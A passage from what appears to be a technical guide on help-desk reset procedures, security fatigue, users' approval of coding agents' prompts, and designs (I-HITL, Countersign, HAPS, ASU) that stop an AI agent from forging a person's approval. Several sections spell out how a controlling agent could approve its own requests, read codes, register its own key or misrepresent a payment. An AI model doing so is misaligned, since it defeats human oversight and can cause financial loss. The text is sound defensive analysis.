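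During the attacks on retailers, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised all organisations to review how their help desks authenticate staff before a reset. In *Incidents impacting retailers*, Ellison and Whitehouse single out employees with extra privileges. When they wrote it, they did not know whether the attacks were connected.

### Imitated voices and faces

Software can now imitate a person's voice from a short recording and replace a face during a live video call. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were imitations of colleagues. That case involved a payment rather than account recovery, but a help desk that trusts a familiar face can be fooled in the same way.

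Imitating an employee's voice helps an attacker little when the help desk agent has never met the employee, as in most large companies. By Clorox's account, nobody checked who was calling, so the voice hardly mattered. Imitation is a greater threat to the checks that companies add afterwards, such as asking a manager to confirm that they recognise the employee, or asking the employee to hold up a passport on a video call. NIST has added requirements against forged images and video to its companion guidelines on remote identity proofing.

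A help desk should rely more on how it reached a person than on how the person sounds or looks. If it calls a number that was already in the employee's personnel file last month, an attacker who can perfectly imitate the employee's voice still has to control the employee's phone.

### A procedure for resets

When the officer reports the lost keys, the employer's help desk has to restore access to the company's systems, and the bank has to register new keys. Both can follow the same steps:

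1. **Call back on a known number.** Staff end the call and dial a number that was on file before the request and has not changed recently. This takes a few minutes and defeats a caller who only has personal details. It fails if someone has taken over the phone number. It also locks out an officer whose phone was in the same bag, so the company needs a second route, such as a visit to an office.
2. **Get a manager's confirmation.** Staff find the manager in the company directory and make the call themselves. The manager should speak to the officer before confirming, because otherwise the manager only knows that the story is plausible. This may take hours, and someone has to be able to stand in when the manager is away.
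3. **Repeat identity proofing.** The officer shows an identity document in person, or goes through a tested remote check. In-person checks are open to fraud too, but attackers can't repeat them at scale as they can online. A remote employee may lose a day, so this step makes most sense for people who can move money or administer systems.
4. **Notify every known address.** The notice should go out before anything changes, and say how to stop the reset. It costs almost nothing. Attackers may try to cause alarm fatigue with repeated requests, so the help desk should limit how many it accepts for one account.
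5. **Wait.** The delay gives the real officer time to see the notice and object.
6. **Limit what the account can do after the reset.** For a few days, the officer can read invoices and prepare payments but cannot pay new suppliers, change account numbers or add further authenticators. This contains mistakes in the earlier steps, though a patient attacker can wait until the limits end.

NIST acknowledges that recovery may involve long waits but doesn't prescribe a length. A simple model helps to choose one. If the officer checks one of the notified addresses at random times, on average every eight hours, the probability of seeing the notice within T hours is 1 − e^(−T/8), which is 12% after one hour, 39% after four and 95% after 24. A one-hour wait would give little protection, and even a day is too short if the officer is on a long flight or on holiday. Notifying the manager as well reduces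 the risk that nobody sees the notice in time.

The delay mostly affects honest people. If a company handles 300 resets a year and one is fraudulent, a 24-hour wait for everyone leaves the other 299 employees without access for a total of 7,176 hours, including nights. If only ten of the resets are for people who can release payments or reset other accounts, limiting the wait to them reduces the total to at most 240 hours. The company can reduce the harm further by letting a second employee approve payments, so that the supplier still gets its €4,800 on time while the officer waits for a new key.

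Help desk staff need to be able to follow the procedure under pressure. A company that judges them by how quickly they end calls rewards them for skipping steps. The reset tool is safer if it stays locked until the call-back and the manager's confirmation are recorded, and if no single employee can override the lock. An urgent request from a senior person should go to a second member of staff, who repeats the checks.

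When a company outsources its help desk, the contract should specify these steps and give the company access to the records. The company can then check 20 resets from the previous month for evidence of each step. For the most powerful accounts, including those of login system administrators, the company can disallow phone resets and require an in-person visit.

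## How often people can be asked before they stop paying attention

Almost every check described so far ends with a person looking at a request and deciding whether to approve it. The bank can prove that the officer's key signed a €4,800 payment to account 4417, but not that the officer read the amount. The more requests the officer gets, the less likely the officer is to read it.

Security fatigue is weariness with security demands in general, which leads people to stop trying. Habituation means people respond less to something the more often they see it, even if they are rested and still care about the risk. A workaround deliberately avoids the check, such as by taping a shared password to a machine. People who are fatigued or habituated still answer the prompt, but those with a workaround may never see it.

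### Studies of fatigue, habituation and workarounds

Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues interviewed 40 computer users for *Security Fatigue*, which NIST (2016) announced in October 2016. They had not set out to study fatigue, but most of the users showed it, according to CyberScoop. The Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* quotes their conclusion that fatigue causes "a sense of resignation and a loss of control". *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (McNeil, 2016) dates the interviews to early 2011. The interviews show that security fatigue exists, but not how many prompts it takes to cause it.

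Diary studies come closer to counting how often people authenticate. For *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (2014), Sasse, Steves and colleagues asked 23 employees of a US government body to record every authentication over 24 hours, to learn how these checks affected behavior and productivity. One day at one employer is limited evidence. *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, which used a wearable diary and also covered things such as car keys, found that 3–12% of attempts by legitimate users failed. At 60 checks a day, that would mean about two to seven failures.

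Habituation can start almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centers dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning.

In a longer study by some of the same researchers, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while showing them 40 security warnings, each four times a day. Attention fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week.

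Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 102 students, because people who pay less attention don't necessarily make worse decisions. Every weekday for three weeks, the students installed three apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. They saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day. They had passed a quiz on four permissions they were supposed to refuse, such as charging purchases to their credit card. Students who always saw the same warning design refused 87% of the dangerous apps at the start and 55% at the end.

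About 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so harmful requests were far more common than in ordinary work. About five warnings a day were enough to make the students careless, even though they still rated their concern about these permissions at 6 out of 7 on average after the experiment. But some students may have reasonably concluded that the store was harmless because nothing bad had happened to their phones.

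Some hospital staff have found ways around automatic logouts. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with and observations of hundreds of medical workers, as well as 19 security and IT specialists. At one hospital, staff put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of a team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. A doctor whose dictation system timed out after five minutes estimated that logging back in took almost 1.5 hours of a 14-hour day. The study gives examples rather than counts, so we can't tell from it how common each workaround is.

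### The dispute over frequent re-login

Hospitals also show why timeouts exist. Koppel and colleagues cite doctors who ordered drugs for the wrong patient because they did not realise the session on the screen was open for someone else.

Supporters of frequent re-login cite the risks of unattended screens and stolen sessions. Oort's *Entra ID Long Running Sessions*, documentation for a security product, warns that very long sessions can increase the chance of hijacking. It recommends ending a session after 16 hours, or after two hours without activity.

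Microsoft argues that needless prompts can train people to enter their credentials without thinking, so they may also enter them into a malicious prompt. By default, its login service Entra ID keeps sessions open for a rolling window of 90 days, but ends them sooner if the password changes or the device no longer meets the organization's rules.

Neither source gives figures to settle the dispute. The studies of warnings make Microsoft's argument plausible, but they did not measure whether frequent logins make people easier to phish. Passkeys weaken the argument because nobody can type one into a fake page. However, someone who approves prompts out of habit may still approve an attacker's device code.

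The argument for short sessions is also incomplete. A 16-hour limit would not have stopped the thieves in the Huntress case, who used some stolen sessions within minutes. It would limit how long a thief could keep using a session if nobody noticed the theft, which a rolling window may not do. For an unattended laptop, a screen lock is more useful than a separate timeout in every application. On company computers joined to Microsoft Entra ID, unlocking the device with a PIN or fingerprint can also count towards the login requirement.

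Microsoft offers a setting that requires a new login every time, for cases such as taking on administrator rights, opening a sensitive application or logging in under circumstances that look risky. Weinert and Kobrinsky announced that Microsoft was extending it to any resource that Entra ID's access policies protect. But Microsoft tells administrators to limit how many applications use the setting, because too many prompts cause fatigue and make phishing easier.

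A sensible compromise for the officer is one login in the morning, a screen lock at lunch, and another check before paying a new supplier. Logging the officer out every two hours would add prompts without tying any of them to a payment.

### Thousands of good requests for each bad one

Suppose an agent sends someone 60 requests each working day, and one in 5,000 is harmful. On average, that person approves about 5,000 good requests over 83 working days, or about four months, before receiving a harmful one. Half of users would receive one within 58 working days, but about 7% would go a full working year of 220 days without receiving any.

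Under these conditions, spending 20 seconds reading each request carefully takes 20 minutes a day, or about 28 hours for each harmful request. That is worthwhile if the harmful request would send €48,000 to a thief, but not if it would delete a scratch file. Few people can make this calculation at the prompt, and they have learned from experience to expect requests to be safe. A company with 1,000 such employees would still face 12 harmful requests every day.

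A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.98% of these requests, compared with 100% for someone who never looked.

### How often people approve coding agents' requests

Coding agents, which write software and run commands, often ask users for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%.

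Most of these requests are probably routine, so the rates alone don't rule out careful review. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are able to say no, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer another design.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

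Habituation during the session could explain that decline, but not why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. Some may already have been in the habit of approving prompts. They were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

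In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant on everyday tasks, with prompts in plain language. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones but only 40% of the excessive ones. They clearly distinguished between the two, but 18 prompts in one short session can't show how they would behave after a month.

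Survey evidence suggests that even careful people pay uneven attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. This doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless, but it suggests that another warning email from their company would have little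 effect.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of 107 software practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. These figures are probably too low, since people tend to overstate how careful they are.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed code changes). Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined over the period.

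Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: the reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, they had too much work, or they had become habituated. They favor habituation, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. However, better code would also attract fewer comments, and the study did not directly measure the code's quality.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31. These counts don't show how risky it is to turn prompts off, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

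### Remedies and the evidence for them

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NIST Survey Suggests Online Users Suffer from Security Fatigue* lists this first among the NIST researchers' three recommendations, followed by making the right choice simple and keeping decisions consistent. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues review, showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. The partial recovery overnight also suggests that a break from prompts helps.

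People don't always make better decisions when they see fewer prompts. In Yan's experiment, one group first set standing rules for the assistant, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. That group blocked 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that saw every prompt. Most of the standing rules required the assistant to ask, and when it did, people approved 67% of the excessive actions.

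For another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and left ten for people to decide, of which seven were excessive. People still approved 46% of the excessive ones. Showing them a higher share of excessive actions did not make them stricter, perhaps because they assumed the system had already removed anything dangerous.

Better direct evidence supports changing a prompt's appearance. In the field experiment with students, one group's warnings rotated through 16 designs, half of them animated. After three weeks, this group still refused 76% of the dangerous apps, compared with 55% in the group whose warnings always looked the same. The changes slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the experiment was too short to show whether people eventually get used to the variety.

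If the real login prompt looks different every day, users are less likely to notice a fake one. A bank could keep the frame and buttons fixed and vary only how it highlights the amount and account number.

Automated checks can replace some human ones. The login service Entra ID, for example, can check a device's condition without interrupting anyone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox that isolates an agent's tools so that they can't do dangerous things. The sandbox is safe but takes work to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

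Automated review of each action takes less setup. In the test with 1,053 people, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

An automated check can also select the requests that a person should see. Suppose it sends a person 89% of the harmful requests and 1% of the good ones. Someone who used to get 60 prompts a day would now get about three a week, and one in 57 would be harmful. If they had been catching 13.6% of all harmful requests, they would match that by catching about 15% of the harmful ones they now see, and they would catch more if they paid closer attention. However, 11% of harmful requests would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

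Reserving prompts for rare and serious acts is consistent with how people say they respond to requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more rights, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The studies of agents did not compare rare and frequent prompts over several months, so the benefit of reserving prompts is still an inference.

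It is still the best choice for the officer, who would see about one payment prompt a day. But if one new supplier in 200 is fraudulent, the officer would typically approve good payments for most of a working year before seeing a bad one. The phone call to the supplier is therefore still necessary, because it can expose a false account number even when the officer barely looks at the screen.

### What to measure

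A company can't tell from its approval rate whether its staff are paying attention. Four measures together give a better picture:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person per day | Who gets too many | It also falls when people turn prompts off |
| Decision time | Answers too fast for anyone to have read the prompt | It may include time when nobody was looking |
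| Refusals | Which kinds of request people question | A careful person may have almost nothing to refuse |
| Response to planted test requests | Whether people catch a request known to be bad | People may learn to recognise the tests |

The company should break down the number of prompts by person, because an average of ten may include someone who gets 200. It should also count permanent "allow" rules and sessions without prompts, so that it doesn't mistake a workaround for an improvement.

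Decision time should start when the prompt appears on the screen, so that it excludes time spent waiting in a queue. In the pull request study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments declined, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. Very short times are easier to interpret. A 40-word prompt takes ten seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so someone who answers after one second can't have read all of it.

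Refusals are most useful when counted separately for each type of request. Yu and colleagues suggest taking a second look at long runs of approvals by one reviewer. That makes sense for pull requests, since the reviewers in their study approved fewer than half of them. But if only one request in 5,000 is harmful, even a perfect reviewer will approve thousands in a row.

Planted requests are the most direct measure of attention, but approving one must never have a real effect. The officer's company could show a test payment whose account number differs from the one on the invoice, and have the server discard any approval. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Managers should treat a missed test first as a sign of a bad prompt or too many prompts, because people who fear punishment may start refusing legitimate requests.

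A few tests per person can show how often a group catches bad requests, but not reliably how often each individual does. If 200 employees each get one test and 14% catch it, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. But someone who catches half of all bad requests will miss three tests in a row one time in eight.

The tests also make suspicious requests more frequent, which may itself help keep people alert. For someone who gets 60 prompts a day over a five-day week, one test a week raises the rate from one in 5,000 to about one in 280.

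No study has established a safe number of prompts that applies to everyone. The students became careless over three weeks with about five prompts a day, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. A company can look for its own limit by planting tests after different numbers of prompts and seeing when its staff start to miss more of the tests.

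## Making sure the person, not the AI agent, gives the approval

Even a well-designed prompt offers no protection if the agent can answer it for the officer. An approval should count only if the agent could not have produced it using everything it can reach. The officer's agent may be able to reach the laptop's screen, keyboard and camera, the work mailbox, text messages copied to the laptop, saved passwords and any session that is still logged in. In tests, AI agents have obtained approvals that services sent to channels the agents could read.

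*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) defines this requirement mathematically and identifies which devices can meet it. HITL stands for "human in the loop", a person who has to approve an agent's critical actions. The I stands for "inalienable", because the agent must not be able to take the approval away from that person.

### Why the agent's own computer cannot carry the proof

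The model has a person, a service, and a computer between them that the agent controls completely. Breckenridge and colleagues defend this pessimistic assumption on the grounds that companies are building agents into all kinds of computers.

The service must accept an approval if the person gives it and nobody interferes, and must never accept one unless the person saw that exact request and agreed to it. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can guarantee both if everything the person and the service exchange passes through the agent's computer.

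The proof compares two situations. In one, the officer sets up an approval method with the bank and then approves the €4,800 payment. In the other, the agent shows the officer nothing and instead runs a program that imitates the officer, passing it the bank's messages and having it answer "yes". The imitation can be perfect because the officer's replies depend only on the incoming messages, which the agent sees, and the decision to approve, which the agent supplies. The bank receives the same replies in both situations, so if it accepts the real approval, it also accepts the fake one.

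In the model, the person and the service start with no shared secret. An existing password wouldn't help for long, since the agent sees it the first time the officer types it. The bank could post the officer a paper list of one-time codes, but the agent could take a code typed for the €4,800 payment and attach it to a different payment. Even if the officer could compute digital signatures in their head, the bank could not tell the officer's key from one the agent had registered.

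### What a trusted device has to add

The officer therefore needs something outside the agent's control, such as a separate device that can keep secrets and sign messages. The device helps only if it has a suitable link to the officer and another to the bank:

| Link | What works | What also works |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and device | The officer can give the device an answer that the agent can't forge | The device can show the officer something that the agent can't read |
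| Device and bank | The device can send the bank a message that the agent can't forge | The bank can send the device something that the agent can't read |

With H for the person, T for the trusted device and S for the service, the requirement is:

(H→T authentic or T→H confidential) and (T→S authentic or S→T confidential)

The agent can't alter or insert messages on an authentic channel, and it can't read messages on a confidential one. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a secure protocol exists if and only if this statement is true.

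The simplest way to link the officer to the device is a button that only a finger can press, next to a screen that shows the payment. A private screen can also work without a button. The device shows "€4,800 to account 4417" and a secret code, and the officer types both into the laptop. The agent can pass the code on but can't generate it, and the code works only for that payment.

The device can send the bank a public key, along with the manufacturer's evidence that the matching private key is inside the device. Alternatively, the bank can put a secret into the device before delivering it. Without either safeguard, the agent could imitate both the device and the officer, and the bank would register the imitation device's key.

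The proof assumes that signatures can't be forged and secret codes can't be guessed, so a builder who uses short codes still has to limit the number of attempts. The agent can't approve a payment, but it can hold up the officer's by dropping or delaying messages.

### When the person hands the approval to the agent

The weak form of the guarantee, weak I-HITL, holds if the officer uses the device as intended. Strong I-HITL holds even if the officer gets tired of prompts and tries to have the agent answer them, for instance by sharing a PIN or changing a setting.

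The difference matters to anyone who relies on the approval as evidence. With only the weak form, the bank can't tell the officer's own approvals from those of an agent the officer gave the means to approve payments. With the strong form, the officer can still approve a bad payment but can't credibly claim afterwards that the agent did it. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this, since the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight without specifying how to prove it.

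Even the strong form assumes that an agent can't physically press a button. A determined officer could build a machine to press it, but could not plausibly deny knowing about the machine.

Three features of a device determine which form it can provide. The first is key attestation, the manufacturer's signed evidence about where a key came from. Without it, the bank can't tell whether the device or the agent holds the key, so the device can't provide even the weak form. The device can provide the strong form if the evidence also shows that the owner can't export the key or otherwise let the agent use it. Many cryptocurrency wallets let the owner copy a recovery phrase that recreates the key, so they can provide only the weak form.

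A trusted display prevents the agent from showing the officer a false request that seems to come from the device. A trusted input is one that software can't operate. Approval by button requires both, because a press only signals "yes" and the officer has to know what they are approving. A trusted keypad can work without a trusted display if the officer types the amount and account number, since the device then signs what the officer typed.

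### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues applied these tests to devices and apps in use today, and to an app of their own called Countersign. The core of their results looks like this:

| Device or method | Trusted display? | Trusted input? | Attested key? | Protected from handover by the owner? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen and keypad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
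| Ledger hardware wallet with the Countersign app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Phone with the Countersign app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Bank card in a separate reader with a keypad | Yes | Yes | In effect, since the bank installed the key | No | Weak |
| FIDO2 security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| World app | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Push approval app | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Neither |
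| Authenticator app that generates codes | No | No | No | No | Neither |
| Code by text message or email | No | No | No | No | Neither |

The officer's security key uses WebAuthn, which belongs to the FIDO2 family of standards along with CTAP. The key meets every requirement except the display. It requires a physical touch and its private key can't leave the hardware, but the laptop controls which payment the officer sees. The Talisman also uses WebAuthn, but it shows the payment on its own screen and signs only after the user enters a PIN on its own keypad. The security key's weakness therefore comes from its missing screen rather than from the standard.

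A push app can show the payment on the phone and ask for a fingerprint. Breckenridge and colleagues used Duo Mobile as their example, in its strictest configuration with all fallbacks off. It still fails because the service gets no proof of where the key is. The app registers its key with an activation code shown on the computer, so an agent that reads the code could register its own key. The service receives only "allow" or "deny" from Duo. If the service trusts Duo to check the phone and display the payment correctly, it could get the strong form on Android, but it can't verify this or prove it to an auditor.

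Authenticator apps generate codes from a secret that the service usually displays as a QR code on the computer. An agent that reads the secret during setup can generate every later code. Codes sent by text message or email can also arrive somewhere the agent can read them. Neither kind of code shows the officer the payment being approved.

The last column shows only pass or fail, so methods with the same grade can still differ in how much protection they give. An agent may be able to use an emailed code without involving anyone, but to use a security key it has to get a person to touch the key and deceive that person about the payment. The officer's company would lose real protection if it replaced its keys with emailed codes because both got the same grade.

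The card reader that shows the full account number is a good choice for an honest officer. It gives only the weak form because an officer could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent the PIN. A bank that wants evidence in case its own customer denies giving approval needs one of the stronger devices.

Some grades depend on assumptions. The World and Duo apps are closed-source, so Breckenridge and colleagues judged them mainly from documentation. The Ledger result depends on an app they wrote themselves.

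### Countersign on phones and hardware wallets

Countersign is a prototype that uses hardware people can already buy. On an Android phone, the €4,800 payment would go like this:

1. The app shows the text of the payment. It prevents other apps from drawing over this screen and checks that nothing covers it.
2. The officer presents a fingerprint or face. The sensor reports to the phone's secure hardware, which ordinary software can't imitate.
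3. The secure hardware signs the exact characters that the app displayed.
4. The bank checks the signature, together with a fresh statement from Google that the app is genuine and the phone's operating system is unmodified.

The app doesn't accept a tap as approval, because accessibility tools let other software tap the screen too. At registration, the bank can also confirm from Google's certificates that the key can't leave the phone and that each use requires a biometric.

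On a Ledger, a small device made for approving cryptocurrency transactions, the officer presses two buttons or holds a finger on the touchscreen to approve. The agent can't run code on the device, so the bank doesn't have to rely on a phone's operating system. However, a standard Ledger isn't enough, because none of the apps available for it provides this kind of approval.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested the system end to end on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex. The core code is short, at about 1,000 lines for the service and 150 for each app, which is encouraging for builders. The tests show that the design works on real devices, but not how people use it or how well it withstands attack.

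The phone versions rely on the operating system to display the payment accurately. Android Protected Confirmation, now deprecated, avoided this reliance, and the FIDO Alliance (2020) had published a format for using it to confirm transactions. The iPhone version is even weaker because Apple gives the bank no way to tell whether someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, and the bank can't verify independently of the app that each signature requires a biometric. On an iPhone, Countersign therefore provides the strong form only if the operating system is intact.

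Attestation also describes a phone at one moment, so it doesn't cover later changes. On Android, the fresh statement from Google limits this gap to the time since the phone last started. On an iPhone, the gap goes back to registration, which may have been years ago.

A bank that follows this design also can't register a phone unless Google or Apple vouches for it. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a participant in a European Union digital identity project strongly urged the developers to drop their plan to depend on the same Google service. A bank should offer a hardware device as an alternative, which would also help customers without a smartphone.

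Finally, Countersign has no backup of the signing key, because if the officer could restore the key elsewhere, they could also give it to the agent. An officer who loses the phone has to register a new one.

### Registering the device before the agent can interfere

All of this protection depends on the bank having registered the officer's key. If the agent registers its own key first, the bank will accept the agent's signatures as the officer's, and no later check will reveal the mistake.

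Attestation lets the bank refuse a key that exists only as software and require one inside a genuine device running the genuine app. But the certificates don't identify the device's owner, so an attacker working with a compromised agent could use their own genuine phone.

The model does not close this gap. It contains one person and one device, so the device belongs to the right person by assumption. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest registering the device from a session the user opened before the agent gained control of the computer, or having the device collect a biometric that the service can check.

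For the officer's company, the safest order is to register the approval device before installing the agent. If the agent is already at work, the officer can go to a bank branch or use a computer that the agent has never had access to. The bank should then apply a few rules:

- **New registrations:** The bank issues a random challenge, and the device includes it in the attestation, so that nobody can reuse old evidence.
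- **Additional devices:** The officer approves a second device on the first one. A login and an emailed code are not enough.
- **Lost devices:** The replacement goes through the full recovery procedure, with a call to a number already on file.
- **Fallbacks:** The bank does not accept a weaker method when the device is unavailable. The payment waits, or a second employee approves it.

The rule on fallbacks will annoy people most, but Breckenridge and colleagues list falling back to text messages and re-registering from a backup among the reasons existing push apps fall short. These fallbacks make sense for ordinary logins, where a locked-out user is often the bigger problem.

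A company can check its setup without staging an attack by listing each step of registration and approval, noting the screen, mailbox or device it uses, and marking the step if the agent can read or operate that screen, mailbox or device. If any route to approval consists only of marked steps, the agent can approve its own requests.

### Which person approved

Even if the bank registered the right phone, it can't tell from a valid signature whether the approval came from the officer or from an assistant whose fingerprint is also enrolled on the phone. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, only a biometric check of the individual at every approval would stop a person from handing the device to somebody else.

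Several companies sell or propose such checks. Microsoft's *Beyond credentials verifying the human* (2026) argues for verifying the person as well as the credential. Its examples include operatives from sanctioned countries who got into more than 300 companies after using altered faces to pass video interviews. The page promotes a product from iProov, a face-verification company, so its recommendation is not neutral.

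iProov (2026) published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) in September and invited others to examine and implement it. McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, describes it as a way to bind a provider's assertion that a human was present and approved to a machine-readable action. Gadgets Magazine's *iProov publishes HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026) lists its contents as procedural rules, test data and a partial implementation. In October, iProov launched the first service that follows the specification, which also makes iProov the first provider whose assertions a customer would have to trust.

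The FIDO Alliance (2024) certified iProov's face check, which compares a live face with the photo on a passport or driving license. In the laboratory's tests, the system accepted the wrong person in 0.021% of attempts and rejected the right one in 0.14%. The rate of wrong acceptances is about twice what NIST tolerates for biometric logins, although comparing a face with an old document photo is probably harder than comparing it with a recent scan. The system accepted none of the imitations that the laboratory presented.

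An agent that controls the laptop may be able to replace the camera's video before it reaches the face check, which is called an injection attack. In February 2026, iProov announced that its system had passed an accredited laboratory's evaluation against such attacks, at the "High" level of a European technical specification. This is useful evidence about the attacks the laboratory tried. But a face is not a secret, and the agent could see everything the camera recorded, so the check relies on the agent being unable to produce a convincing video. The agent also still controls the payment details on the screen, so the real officer could pass the face check and approve a payment to the wrong account.

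World's credential, World ID, shows that the holder is a unique human, which World establishes with an iris scan or an identity document. That helps a website exclude bots and duplicate accounts, but the bank needs to know that the approval came from the finance officer, so the bank itself would have to link the credential to the officer's account.

World also offers a package that requires a World ID proof before an agent may act. Breckenridge and colleagues found that the World app shows the person a description written by the agent, and that the proof does not cover this description. The person usually approves by tapping the screen, which software can imitate. The app can compare a live selfie with the stored image, but the proof doesn't record whether it did. Under a draft change, the phone's hardware would sign the result of a biometric check, and the app could then provide the strong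 form for actions that a service has registered in advance.

| Proposal | What the bank learns about the person | What ties the approval to the payment | Whom the bank has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countersign on Android | Someone whose biometric the phone accepts | A signature over the displayed text | Google and the phone's hardware |
| HAPS | A provider asserts that a human was present and approved | The assertion is bound to a machine-readable action | The provider |
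| World's approval package | The holder of a World ID responded | The proof covers an action but not its description | World |

World's other products have different aims. AgentKit, which World developed with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, links an agent's wallet to a verified person, so it supports delegation rather than trying to prevent it. World says it provides "programmable proof of unique human" (quoted in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World launched tools for banks in October that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and agent verification. The grade for the World app may not apply to these products.

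For now, a bank would do best to combine the two kinds of evidence. A device with a trusted display can show which payment was approved, and a biometric check on that device, matched against a scan from registration, can show that the officer approved it. *What proof of human presence must mean* (Gervais, 2026) likewise argues that biometric checks for agents must establish presence and link a deliberate approval to a specific action. The FIDO Alliance has begun work on standards for agents, and a supporter on its board describes binding human intent to agent action as the hard part.

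NIST requires a non-biometric alternative. If that alternative is a PIN, the officer can share it, and the bank again knows only which device the approval came from.

### Whether the person read the request

No device or face scan in this comparison shows that the officer read the payment. Breckenridge and colleagues exclude from their model whether the person read the request, understood it, or approves everything by habit. They write that Countersign can provide evidence of human approval but not of "due attention".

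The model also treats each request separately, so an agent can still cause harm even when every approval is genuine. Suppose the officer cancels a mistaken €4,800 payment and approves a corrected one. If the agent blocks the cancellation but lets the new payment through, the company pays twice, even though the officer approved both payments. The bank can prevent this by presenting the two steps as one request that succeeds or fails as a whole.

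## Showing the person what the AI agent will do

A phone with a trusted display can show that the officer approved the text on its screen. But if the agent writes that text, it may not match the payment the agent requested, and the bank will pay what the agent requested.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions for treating an approval as a second factor. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that follows. They break these conditions down into seven properties and built a gateway, ASU (Agent Step-Up), to test them:

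| Property | What can happen without it | What ASU does |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The agent produces the approval itself | Takes approvals only from a passkey on the user's phone |
| Binding | An approval for one payment releases another | Carries out only the action it saved before asking |
| Single use | One approval pays twice | Marks each approval as used |
| Trusted rendering | The person reads something other than what will happen | Writes the approval text itself |
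| Verifiable record | Nobody outside can check what the user's device approved | Keeps the passkey's signature |
| Scope | A standing permission covers more than the person agreed to | Puts signed limits on such permissions |
| Flood resistance | The agent gets a "yes" by asking often enough | Limits requests |

As they acknowledge, other designs already contain most of ASU's parts. Their main contribution is to measure what each part achieves.

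### The €4,800 payment, step by step

The officer's company would run ASU on its own server, between the agent and the bank. The gateway would hold the bank credentials, so the agent could not pay anyone without going through it.

1. At 10:01 the agent asks the gateway to pay €4,800 to account 4417. It can add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway rewrites the request as a fixed description, which includes the type of action, every detail of the payment, the user, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation and computes a digest of the rest.
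3. The company's policy determines whether the gateway allows the action, refuses it or asks the officer. It has to ask about a first payment to an account.
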